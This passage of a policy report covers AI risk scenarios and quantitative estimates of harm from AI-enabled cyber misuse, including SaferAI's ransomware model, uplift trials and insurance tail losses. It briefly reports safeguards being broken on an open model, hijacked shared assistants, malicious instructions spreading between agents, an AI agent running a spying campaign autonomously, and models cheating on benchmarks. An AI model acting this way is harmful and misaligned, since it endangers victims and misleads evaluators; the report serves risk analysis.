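The group found a gap in its own plan by writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before AI surpasses the best human programmers. Neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. The group added a crash programme earlier in the scenario to develop that technology, and changed its real policy priorities to match.

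Asking who benefits from a deployment decision and who has a reason to work around it is also useful for scenarios of misuse and market power. Suppose a developer sells its best hacking model only to fifty approved security firms. Those firms benefit from keeping the list short, and the developer can raise its price because no one else sells anything as good. The firms it turned away have a reason to fund an open competing model, and criminals have a reason to bribe an employee at one of the fifty. A scenario writer who keeps both the price and the list unchanged for three years needs a reason, such as a contract that caps the price.

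The AI Futures Project lists four costs of the method:

- Readers get hung up on details, because a story doesn't mark which parts the author is confident about or which ones matter to the argument.
- Stories take longer to read than a short list of principles, which is a problem for busy officials.
- Writing in detail can make authors more confident while they are still confused about the parts they skipped over. The group calls this illusory confidence.
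- Authors can become anchored on one scenario, although even their best guess may be unlikely.

The group considers anchoring perhaps the biggest of these risks, so it writes several scenarios with different starting points. It relies on outside reviewers to counter illusory confidence, and it argues that abstract proposals leave even more confusion unresolved.

A reader who commented on the post objected to the question about incentives, arguing that national leaders often act out of ego or on a whim, so nobody can predict their actions from their interests. The group accepts that actors misjudge their interests or fail to coordinate, but wants the writer to state the reason each time. That is probably the right rule for a stress test, which can use a supplier's panic or a minister's pride as a shock if the analyst clearly identifies it as an assumption.

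### Five deployment variables

A joint test of misuse and market power needs at least five facts about deployment for every year of the path:

- Access terms are who may use a model, at what price, after what checks, and when the supplier may cut them off. They affect how easily an attacker can get in and how hard a supplier can squeeze its customers.
- The open-weight lag is the time before anyone can download a model as good as the best closed one. A short lag helps attackers, but it also limits what the leading supplier can charge.
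- The gap between internal and public models is how far a developer's own systems are ahead of those it sells. A wide gap gives a few insiders abilities that nobody outside can match or easily check.
- Autonomy is what AI systems may do without a person's approval, such as moving money or changing software. The more they may do, the faster a hijacked system can cause harm and the harder it is for the customer to go back to human staff.
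- Spread of use is how many organisations rely on AI, for which jobs, and how many of them share a supplier.

The Government Office for Science's scenarios contain much of this information, though not all of it as numbers.

| Variable | Open Frontier | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access terms | Many suppliers, low prices | Two US companies dominate, but most uses are affordable | A US public-private partnership decides who gets the best systems |
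| Open-weight lag | Much shorter than before | About 18 months | Major developers no longer release weights |
| Internal–public gap | Not given | Not given | About six months |
| Autonomy | Often considerable, with periodic human checks | Agents complete whole projects, and people approve big decisions | People approve decisions they barely understand |
| Spread of use | A sizeable minority of firms, at about the speed of the internet | A majority of firms, at unprecedented speed | Most firms, faster than any earlier technology |

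The blank cells are a problem for a test of misuse by a few actors, because the main danger in such misuse comes from insiders with much better models than everyone else. An analyst would have to fill in the cells and try several values.

Deployment variables should also vary separately from capability. The office generally assumes that better AI leads to more use, but it acknowledges that law, cost or public distrust could keep use low even when AI is very capable. Scenarios should test mediocre AI in wide use as well, because a water company that lets an unreliable agent control its pumps can do a lot of damage without any advance in AI.

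Some starting values for these paths are available. The office cites figures that about one in four British firms used AI in 2026. For autonomy, it cites an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute of more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI to outside tools. In the analysis, earlier finance interfaces mostly let AI read and analyse data, while new ones increasingly let it move assets and trade.

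The variables need adapting to each sector. When Britain's health department used the scenarios, it took highly capable AI as given and kept only the three scenarios that assume it. It redefined access as the infrastructure needed to deploy AI and the dependence this creates. It also broadened adoption to include whether using AI would build the country's own abilities or lock the health service into one company's platform, a question about market power that a numerical adoption score would not cover.

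### Turning a story into yearly values

CFG shows one way to turn scenario descriptions into numbers. It starts from the largest training run of 2024, which it puts at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and gives each scenario a yearly growth factor and a rate at which that growth slows (2.5 and 0.7 for Plateau, 3.5 and 0.9 for Take-off). If each year's growth factor is the previous one multiplied by the slowing rate, the largest run in 2026 uses about 2 × 10²⁷ operations in Plateau and 5 × 10²⁷ in Take-off. By 2028, Take-off's largest run is about 17 times the size of Plateau's.

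CFG then departs from the trend when a scenario calls for it, for instance by slowing growth after an invasion of Taiwan. It does the same for the automation of AI research, using scores on a set of research tasks, where a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. The best score in 2024 was 0.75. CFG raises the score by roughly 0.05 to 0.1 a year in the slower scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in the faster ones. It considers the differences between scenarios more informative than any single figure.

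Deployment variables can go through the same process. The example below turns part of the Transformation Economy scenario into yearly values. Leading models could complete 12-hour software tasks in February 2026, and the example doubles that length every seven months. The open-weight lag grows in equal steps from three months today to the scenario's 18. If the lag is *L* months, an open model can complete tasks 2^(−*L*/7) times as long as the leading model can. The share of firms using AI rises from 25% to 65%, a figure chosen to represent the scenario's "majority".

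| February | Leading model's task length | Open-weight lag | Open model's task length | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months | 9 hours | 25% |
| 2027 | 39 hours | 6.75 months | 20 hours | 35% |
| 2028 | 130 hours | 10.5 months | 46 hours | 45% |
| 2029 | 420 hours | 14.25 months | 100 hours | 55% |
| 2030 | 1,400 hours | 18 months | 230 hours | 65% |

In this scenario, open models fall far behind the leader, but an attacker using one in 2030 can still complete tasks about 25 times as long as in 2026. A longer lag gives defenders more time, though whether it is enough depends on how fast they can fix their systems.

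An analyst can now add a shock to a particular year. If someone stole the best closed model and published its weights in February 2029, open models' lag would drop to zero, and the tasks they can handle would jump from 100 hours to 420. By then, more than half of all firms would have AI systems that could be targets.

The straight lines are the weakest part of the example. In the office's scenario, the big workforce changes come suddenly from 2029, so the analyst should also try a version in which use stays near 30% until 2028 and then jumps. The final figure is the same, but firms have much less time to arrange a second supplier.

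### Checking the slow paths against late 2026

Paths of AI capability go out of date, and the slow ones are currently doing so fastest. In the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario, AI can manage four-hour software tasks in 2030. According to the Government Office for Science, leading models had already reached 12 hours by February 2026, the month the OECD published the scenario.

Task length is a rough measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model, was 2.3 times the central estimate. METR had also timed human experts on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Even if the 12-hour figure were 2.3 times too high, the true length would be a little over five hours, still above the path's limit for 2030.

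Progress Slows also looks too slow. Its limit for mid-2030 is two days, which the growth assumptions imply is 48 hours of human work. At the seven-month doubling rate, leading models would pass 48 hours in about April 2027. Growth since March 2024 has been faster, with a doubling about every three months, and at that rate they would have passed it by August 2026. The slow path may still hold for robots, which Hobbs and colleagues expect to improve much less than software skills.

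CFG's Plateau, a year-by-year scenario finished in April 2025, can be checked against events. In it, shortages of good data and investment have stopped companies from training ever-larger models by late 2026, and progress has levelled off. But in November 2026 the economist Jason Furman wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that data-centre construction was set to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in US history. Progress has not levelled off either. On FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, Hobbs and colleagues reported a rise from 2% to 20% between 2024 and 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the test's hardest tier.

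The Government Office for Science's slow trajectory, which covers Slow Burn and Open Frontier, is harder to judge because it allows for considerable progress. In 2030, AI on this trajectory beats experts in software, cybersecurity and optimisation but remains poor at producing new insights. Mathematics joins the fields where AI far outperforms experts only on the office's middle trajectory. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly computers can multiply large grids of numbers, is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier described in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The slow trajectory therefore already looks too slow, at least for mathematics. It could still be right that AI will struggle with negotiation, strategy and sensitive judgement in 2030.

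The measures can also go out of date. CFG uses training compute as a proxy for capability, including in its definition of a powerful open model. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10²⁶ operations. An open model could therefore be dangerous and still fall far below CFG's threshold of 10²⁷.

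### Retiring a path

Scenario writers should decide what would make them revisit a path before they publish it. For each path, they can agree on signposts, which are observable events that show which path the world is on, and name the source of each measurement. For Progress Stalls, the signpost could have been a software task length above four hours, even at the lower end of METR's range. That rule would have prompted a review of the path within months.

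Scenarios that use METR's time horizons as a signpost need a backup, because METR warns on its occasionally updated page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some models and measure others long after their release. Its test could also reach its ceiling as models improve. If task lengths doubled every three months, they would pass a full working year around the end of 2027, and few testers could afford to time human experts on tasks that long.

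When part of a path fails, analysts should remove only that part. Plateau was wrong about investment and progress by late 2026, but in one of its endings, researchers break the safeguards on an open model and criminals use the result to automate hacking. This could happen even if AI keeps improving, so an analyst can move it to a faster path. Likewise, Slow Burn's cautious, limited use of AI could be combined with a much higher capability score.

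The slow paths also need a replacement. Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau, so a new mild case might hold capability at the level of late 2026 while use keeps spreading. If analysts only deleted the slow paths, all their remaining tests would be based on rapid progress, and they would miss the harm that existing models could do as more organisations come to depend on them.

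How often to check depends on how long a set of scenarios takes to produce. The office built its first scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025. When it revised them, it merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off and wrote Augmented Growth to take its place. CFG warns that even a month or two can substantially change the likely course of AI, so a yearly review is probably too slow for capability. An organisation could sensibly check the signposts every three months and rerun any test whose path has failed, starting with the tests it passed.

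## Estimating how much AI adds to harm from misuse

A capability path shows what AI could do in a given year, but a ministry or an insurer needs to know how much harm would follow. The most detailed attempt to convert one into the other comes from SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, and a team of outside specialists. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the harm from a type of cyberattack by multiplying four numbers:

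expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Their worked example is ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees, in which criminals lock a firm's data and demand payment. The team assumes that without AI, ten criminal groups of about ten people would each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts would succeed, and each success would cost the victim about $0.8 million. The expected harm is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. This is an average over all the ways a year could turn out, so a single year could be far worse.

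Uplift is how much AI increases any of the four numbers. Because the formula multiplies them, modest increases compound. If AI raised each by 20%, harm would roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

### The six steps

The first step is to choose which attacks to model. Murray and colleagues describe each attack by its attacker, target and general method, with attackers ranging from amateurs to the best-resourced state agencies. They chose nine, including invoice fraud by amateurs, ransomware against small and large firms, sabotage of infrastructure, and state espionage. They kept only attacks in which they expected AI to help noticeably, so finding uplift in most of the nine would not be surprising.

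The second step splits each attack into the four numbers, and the chance of success into stages. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. The ransomware example has nine uncertain stages, with chances of success between 50% and 90%, and the attack fails if any stage fails. Each chance assumes that the attacker has got through the earlier stages, so the overall chance is the product:

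*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₉ ≈ 6.4%

Uplift therefore matters most at the weakest stages. If AI made one of the 90% stages certain and changed nothing else, the overall chance would rise only to about 7%, whereas it would rise to nearly 10% if AI instead raised the 50% stage to 75%.

In the third step, the team estimated the baseline harm that attackers would cause without useful AI. It relied on surveys, police cases and security companies' reports, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. These sources disagree widely. Estimates of the mean ransom payment range from about $0.55 million to $3.9 million, partly because they cover different years and firms of different sizes. The team used $0.55 million for its small firms, assumed that 30% of victims pay, and added $0.65 million for recovery. As a check, it calculated that each criminal group would collect about $2.1 million a year in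 ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which is plausible for this kind of crime.

The fourth step is to choose indicators, which are measurements that stand in for AI's capability. From more than twenty cybersecurity benchmarks, the team picked two, each with 40 tasks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, which the team ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For "late-2025 AI", the team used a Cybench score of 55% and a BountyBench score of 12.5%. Some indicators are poorly matched to the factors they are used to predict. For example, the team used Cybench to predict the size of ransom payments, but admitted that the two probably have little to do with each other.

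In the fifth step, experts connect the benchmark scores to the four numbers. A typical question is how likely a given attacker is to get through a given stage with an AI that can solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a two-round Delphi study. For each of about 50 questions, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers online and estimated again. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's shorter account of the work, this process took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for the small-firm ransomware scenario alone.

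For the other eight scenarios, the team used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate experts. It gave the model five professional profiles, asked it the same kind of questions in each role, and had one human expert look for implausible answers.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. The team turns each expert's answers into ranges of values, some more likely than others. A program then picks one expert at random, draws a random value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values, repeating this 100,000 times. An analyst can use the resulting spread of totals to estimate, for example, the chance that harm exceeds $1 billion. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), argues that regulators could set limits on such figures, as aviation regulators do when they allow less than one catastrophic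 failure per billion flight hours.

### How much uplift the models show

In seven of the nine models, estimated harm was higher with late-2025 AI than without AI. It was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, a level the team calls saturation. The biggest increase from late-2025 AI was in phishing by amateurs.

The two exceptions were espionage by leading states and ransomware against large firms, where late-2025 AI appeared to reduce harm. The simulated experts reasoned that the tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. But the apparent reduction is partly an artefact of the method, because the experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which by itself lowered the averages.

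The simulated experts' answers for small-firm ransomware show the size of the increases.

| | No AI | Late-2025 AI | AI that saturates both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.95 million |
| The four multiplied | $102 million | $260 million | $590 million |
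| Most common simulated total | – | $103 million | $196 million |
| 5th to 95th percentile of simulated totals | – | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The first four rows use the most likely value for each factor. Multiplying these values gives harm of about 2.5 times the baseline with late-2025 AI and nearly 6 times at saturation. Most of the late-2025 increase comes from the chance of success, which rises by a factor of 1.7, while the other three factors each rise by a factor of 1.2 or less. That pattern is specific to this attack, since no single factor drove the increase across all nine models.

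The baseline of $102 million and the simulated $103 million measure different things, so their closeness doesn't show that late-2025 AI added almost nothing. The baseline is the product of best guesses, while $103 million is the most common outcome in a simulation where a few very bad outcomes pull the average far higher. A published total is hard to interpret without the method used to calculate it.

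The width of the ranges is more worrying than the increases. With late-2025 AI, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom, so a government could not tell from it whether ransomware attacks on small firms are a minor problem or cost more than a billion dollars a year.

The human experts expected much more uplift in total harm than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as much. The two groups estimated similar probabilities, differing by 6% on average and at most 15%, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed with one another most about quantities, and this disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. That may reflect real uncertainty about powerful AI, but estimates of the number of attackers also have more room to differ because, unlike probabilities, they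 have no upper limit.

With nine people, a single odd answer can change the result a lot. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. Simulated experts avoid some of these problems, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that they are cheap and fast enough for analysts to repeat the exercise as threats change. But simulated experts are more alike than real ones, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

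### Whether to ask for the total instead

One commenter on SaferAI's account doubts that the detail helps. A formula with fixed factors leaves out the fact that criminals launch many more attacks when attacks pay well, and that firms spend more on defence when they lose more. An expert who gives a single figure for total harm can allow for both. SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts who give only a total may each be imagining a different scenario. Its approach also shows where the harm comes from, which a single total does not.

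The reader is right on one point. If experts agree on the small questions but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how to combine the small answers, and the study's organisers made that choice themselves. SaferAI accepts that its models are too static and would like to run both approaches side by side, but has not yet had the time and money.

Biosecurity researchers have tried asking forecasters for the total risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes how 46 experts and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI had certain capabilities,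 such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. These estimates are simple enough for a minister to use, but they don't show which defence would bring the risk back down.

Treating the four factors as independent also affects the estimate. Suppose AI is equally likely to leave the number of attempts unchanged or to triple it, and the same is true of damage per success. If the two vary independently, harm averages four times the baseline. If they always rise together, because profitable attacks attract more attempts, harm averages five times the baseline, and the probability of the worst outcome, nine times the baseline, rises from 25% to 50%.

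Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes using copulas, functions that link several uncertain quantities so that they move together. SaferAI left them out because experts would have had to estimate even more numbers. Perrier also suggests borrowing data from similar processes where AI data are missing, then adding a small chance of an extreme loss, which can dominate the result. If 1% of successful attacks cost $100 million, as might happen when one spreads through a shared system, the average damage per success rises from $0.8 million to about $1.8 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their experts' ranges probably do not capture such losses well.

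### Benchmarks that attackers' tools have outgrown

The team chose its two benchmarks partly because AI had not yet saturated them, but AI saturated Cybench within months. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) notes that Anthropic reported pass rates near 100% for its Claude Opus 4.6 model and declared the benchmark saturated. The hypothetical AI in the last column of the table therefore now exists for every factor that depends on Cybench.

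Cybench informs half of the ten factors that experts estimated for ransomware, but mostly ones where they expected little uplift. Moving only the factors informed by Cybench to their saturated values raises estimated harm from about $260 million to $280 million. The rest of the increase, to $590 million, depends on BountyBench. Its published scores date from 2025, and newer ones do not seem to be public.

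Even the 2025 score depends on which part of the test an analyst uses. *BountyBench* (2025) reports that the best agents detected 12.5% of the flaws but exploited 67.5% and patched 90%. The SaferAI team used the detection score, which made AI look much further from saturation than either of the other scores would have.

Other tests give some idea of AI's cyber abilities in 2026. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), which also covers leading Western models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93 on CVE-Bench and 83.6 on CyberGym. On the harder ExploitGym, it scored 25 in the two-hour version and 35 in the six-hour version. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which is a different test from Cybench, measures how well models find and patch security bugs, and its top score in November was 80%. Of these tests, ExploitGym is the best candidate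 to replace Cybench because its best score is still far below the maximum.

High scores can also overstate ability. *Every Model Cheats* reports that models of every type and size sometimes take a shortcut to the answer instead of solving the task, and that developers often publish cybersecurity scores without checking for this. The tests that most resemble real attacks still point to rapid progress. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes a 2026 model that completed every simulated attack set by Britain's AI Security Institute.

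Benchmark scores also leave out price. XBOW, a security company that The Decoder cites, found that a cheaper model given more time often matched or beat Claude Mythos Preview at a lower cost. The SaferAI scenarios include amateurs with budgets of up to $1,000, and for them the relevant score is the best one a model can reach within that budget.

### What trials with people measure

The formula requires an estimate of how much better a person does with AI's help, but a benchmark tests AI by itself. The natural way to estimate this is a randomised trial, in which some participants get AI and others don't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that researchers use "uplift" to mean several things. It recommends stating which AI system a trial tests, on which outcome, for which people, and compared with what. The comparison matters here because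 the SaferAI baseline is a criminal without useful AI, while participants without AI in most trials can still search the internet.

The largest public trial of this kind in biology found little benefit from AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it.

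So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a substantial effect, and the result is consistent with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or raising it 2.6 times. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also progressed further at 21 of the 22 steps in the procedures. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

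Trials done on a computer give very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biosecurity-related questions with help from several leading models. Their accuracy was 4.16 times that of novices without AI, according to a comparison of trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The comparison also includes a 2024 exercise with 15 teams that found no significant uplift, and a later trial that measured an uplift of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.

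| Evidence | Uplift | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 15 teams, 2024 | Not significant | Planning with the web, with or without AI |
| 153 novices, 2025 | 1.4 (0.74 to 2.62) | Hands-on laboratory work |
| Novices with several models | 4.16 | Questions on a computer |

The larger uplift, found on computer tasks, may be a better guide to cybercrime than the smaller one found in the laboratory. Hackers also work on computers, and they don't need hands-on laboratory skills, which are hard to learn from text. However, neither biology trial tested hacking.

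The contrast also bears on the epidemic forecast, in which experts tied the rise in risk partly to AI matching virologists on a test. Hong and colleagues note that leading models already outperform experts on biology benchmarks, including ones on troubleshooting, but the novices in their laboratory did only slightly better with them. Anyone who raises a risk estimate because of a test score should check whether the model also helps people do the work in practice.

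At best, a trial measures one of the formula's four numbers, the chance of success. It doesn't measure how many more people would attempt an attack, because the researchers recruit a fixed number of participants. It covers only the models available when it runs, and those in the laboratory trial were more than a year old by December 2026. A trial also can't test the most capable attackers, because nobody can recruit a state's best hackers and assign half of them to work without AI.

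### What real attacks show

Reports of actual misuse avoid the artificial setting, but they usually come from companies that see only their own customers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic scored each account on who the user was, how much the AI contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

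Part of that rise may come from better detection, as Guru and colleagues say. The score also measures how worrying a case is, not whether an attack worked. Anthropic adds its three elements together so that a user who builds a dangerous tool scores highly even without a known victim. That makes sense for a company deciding whom to investigate, but it means a higher score can't go into the formula as a higher chance of success or more damage.

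The accounts can still be used to check the SaferAI models' estimates of where AI helps. The human experts thought that late-2025 AI would raise the chance of success mainly by helping attackers gain wider permissions inside a network. In Anthropic's data, that stage accounts for only 2.4% of observed activity. Preparation accounts for far more, and 84% of the accounts used AI to avoid detection. The ransomware model has no separate stage for avoiding detection, because the team includes it in the other stages. Heavy use doesn't prove large uplift, because criminals may use AI most for things they could already do. Even so, a model should be re-examined if its stages don't match how criminals use AI.

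The most dangerous account in the sample belonged to a spying campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number of methods, but this one stood out because an AI agent linked the stages and made decisions along the way without waiting for a person. The formula estimates each stage separately, so it can account for an attacker who runs all the stages faster only through a guess about more attempts.

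A sample of banned accounts also has no denominator, because nobody knows how many criminals use AI without being caught or use open models that no company monitors. Nobody knows how many of the 832 would have attacked without AI, either. The sample can show that misuse exists and is changing, and it gives a minimum number of attackers on one company's service.

SaferAI has not yet checked its estimates against incident data. The companion paper suggests reviewing a model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage but yearly losses barely change. A 2.5-fold rise in total harm could be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, since one survey the team used found that the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025. Analysts would need several years of consistent figures for the same kind of victim, and some record of whether the attackers used AI.

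Losses might also stay flat because defences improved. The SaferAI models hold defences constant, on the grounds that attackers tend to adopt AI faster. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that both sides can now find software flaws automatically and that the harder part is fixing them in time. Once a developer publishes a fix, attackers can target everyone who has not installed it, so faster discovery may raise the risk before it lowers it.

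### Running a path through the formula

A scenario's path can supply the two inputs that the formula lacks, which are the AI systems attackers have in each year and how many attackers use them. The Transformation Economy path worked out earlier gives the first through its open-weight lag, which grows from 3 months to 18, and the second through its share of firms using AI.

Suppose that criminals rely on open models and take up AI at the same pace as firms, which is probably too slow. Suppose also that the best closed models saturate BountyBench by the start of 2027. In February 2027, open models match the closed models of July 2026, which had saturated Cybench but perhaps not BountyBench. By February 2028 they match the closed models of March 2027, which had saturated both. If *u* is the share of groups using AI, and *H* is the harm if all of them did, then

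harm in a year = $102 million + *u* × (*H* − $102 million)

| February | What open models can do | Harm if every group used them | Share of groups using them | Estimated yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Late-2025 level | $260 million | 25% | $140 million |
| 2027 | Saturate Cybench | $280 million | 35% | $160 million |
| 2028 | Saturate both | $590 million | 45% | $320 million |
| 2029 | Saturate both | $590 million | 55% | $370 million |
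| 2030 | Saturate both | $590 million | 65% | $420 million |

Harm doubles between 2027 and 2028, when open models reach the top of BountyBench. After that, the third column stops changing, although on this path open models can complete tasks five times as long in 2030 as in 2028. The benchmarks have no harder tasks, so the formula treats the AI of 2030 like that of 2028, and harm grows after 2028 only because more groups use it.

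The same ceiling keeps the estimate from reflecting shocks. If someone stole the best closed model in February 2029 and published its weights, as in the earlier example, the estimate for that year would stay at $370 million. To test that shock, an analyst needs a harder indicator, such as ExploitGym, and a new round of expert estimates for it.

The analyst can add defences to the table in the same way. If faster repairs halved every group's chance of success by 2030, the estimate for that year would fall from $420 million to $210 million. Because a stress test is about severe outcomes, the analyst should also carry forward the top of the range. If every group used AI that saturates both benchmarks, the worst 5% of simulated years would start at $2.9 billion, about five times the $590 million in the table.

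## Measuring misuse by a few actors or through shared systems

The four-factor formula produces an average, which works for measuring harm from ransomware gangs that attack thousands of firms one at a time, but not harm from concentrated misuse. When attackers get in through a system that many organisations share, the losses come at the same time, and the average doesn't show how bad the worst year could be. Misuse by the people who control a powerful AI system may happen only once, so there is no record to average.

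### One hundred firms and one assistant

Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious cyberattack in any year, and each attack costs $1 million. The expected loss is $1 million a year, whether the firms have nothing in common or all use one AI assistant that a criminal could hijack.

Insurers therefore also look at how much they could lose in a rare bad year. In any one year, losses have a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding the 1-in-100-year loss and a 0.4% chance of reaching or exceeding the 1-in-250-year loss. The names can be misleading, because a 1-in-100-year loss has nearly a 10% chance of occurring within ten years. Probable maximum loss is a looser term for the most an insurer expects to lose in a defined severe event, and insurers often state it at one of these two levels.

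| | Every firm's risk is separate | Half the risk comes from the shared assistant | All the risk comes from the shared assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Chance of a year with no loss | 37% | 60% | 99% |
| 1-in-100-year loss | $4 million | $3 million | $100 million |
| 1-in-250-year loss | $4 million | $100 million | $100 million |

If the firms' risks are independent, five or more firms suffer an attack in only about one year in 300. If all the risk comes from the assistant, 99 years in 100 pass without any loss, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety.

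The middle column is probably the most realistic and the easiest to misread. Its 1-in-100-year loss is lower than that of firms with nothing in common, but all 100 firms have a 1-in-200 chance of failing together, which appears only at the 1-in-250 level. An analyst should therefore report losses at several levels, and what happens if the shared system fails, however unlikely that seems.

### How insurers estimate the bad years

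Published tail figures need the same care. Claims Journal's *Property Insurers Exposed to $12.5B in 'Silent Cyber' Losses, Market Analysts Say* (2021) reports a 1-in-100-year estimate of $12.5 billion in cyber losses that US property insurers had neither expected nor priced. Only $3 billion of that came from catastrophes. The rest came from attritional losses, which Mican's *What recent cyber incidents really taught us about cyber catastrophe risk* describes as frequent, small losses that insurers pay out of earnings.

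AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, may be creating a similar unpriced risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) warns that most of insurers' exposure to agents sits inside existing policies that never mention them. The group wants modellers to write AI catastrophe scenarios that define the event, trace how losses spread, and estimate the probable maximum loss and the 1-in-100 or 1-in-250-year loss. Trout works for a company that develops an AI insurance standard, so he has an interest in the market growing. But the group's complaint about missing data is hard to dispute, because it found nobody systematically tracking what share of deployed agents rely on the same models, clouds or outside tools.

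Specialists disagree about whether AI creates new single points of failure. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, analysts at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter argued that AI alone doesn't create the kind that usually worries catastrophe modellers, though it is likely to make cyber events more frequent and severe. Trout and colleagues count the leading model providers as single points of failure, but acknowledge two safeguards. Each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider.

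A backup helps when a model goes down, but it does not undo the damage if a hijacked assistant has already copied a firm's files. It also does not help against an attack that works on every provider's models, such as a malicious instruction that spreads from agent to agent. Trout and colleagues say researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind, but none has yet caused a major loss.

Past events provide a rough scale for losses. CyberCube's *News & Insights* put insured losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, a failure of widely used security software, at $400 million to $1.5 billion, a nearly fourfold range even though the event had already happened. An attack on a single company can also cost more than a widespread outage. Uddagiri (2026), in *Introducing Moody's RMS™ Cyber Solutions Version 10.0*, cites an estimate of £1.9 billion for the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover, which stopped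 the carmaker's production for five weeks and hurt its suppliers.

Insured losses are also the wrong measure for a government. Insurance Insider US's *Stringent event wordings could reduce 1-in-100-year US cyber loss by 55%-65%* reports CyberCube's finding that strict policy wording could cut the insurance industry's loss by up to 65%. If a $10 billion insured loss fell to $3.5 billion that way, policyholders would bear the other $6.5 billion.

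Analysts may be able to adapt an existing cyber risk model instead of building everything themselves. Beazley, Gallagher Re and Munich Re have extended their free model of extreme malware to cover supply-chain concentration and dependence on outside IT services, according to Moneycab's *Beazley, Gallagher Re und Munich Re erweitern Modell zur Bewertung von Cyberrisiken*. Users can enter their own assumptions, so a ministry could model an AI supplier in place of an IT one.

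### The AI Monoculture Index

The finance paper *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* proposes a single number for tracking this kind of dependence, the AI Monoculture Index:

index = adoption × similarity × feedback

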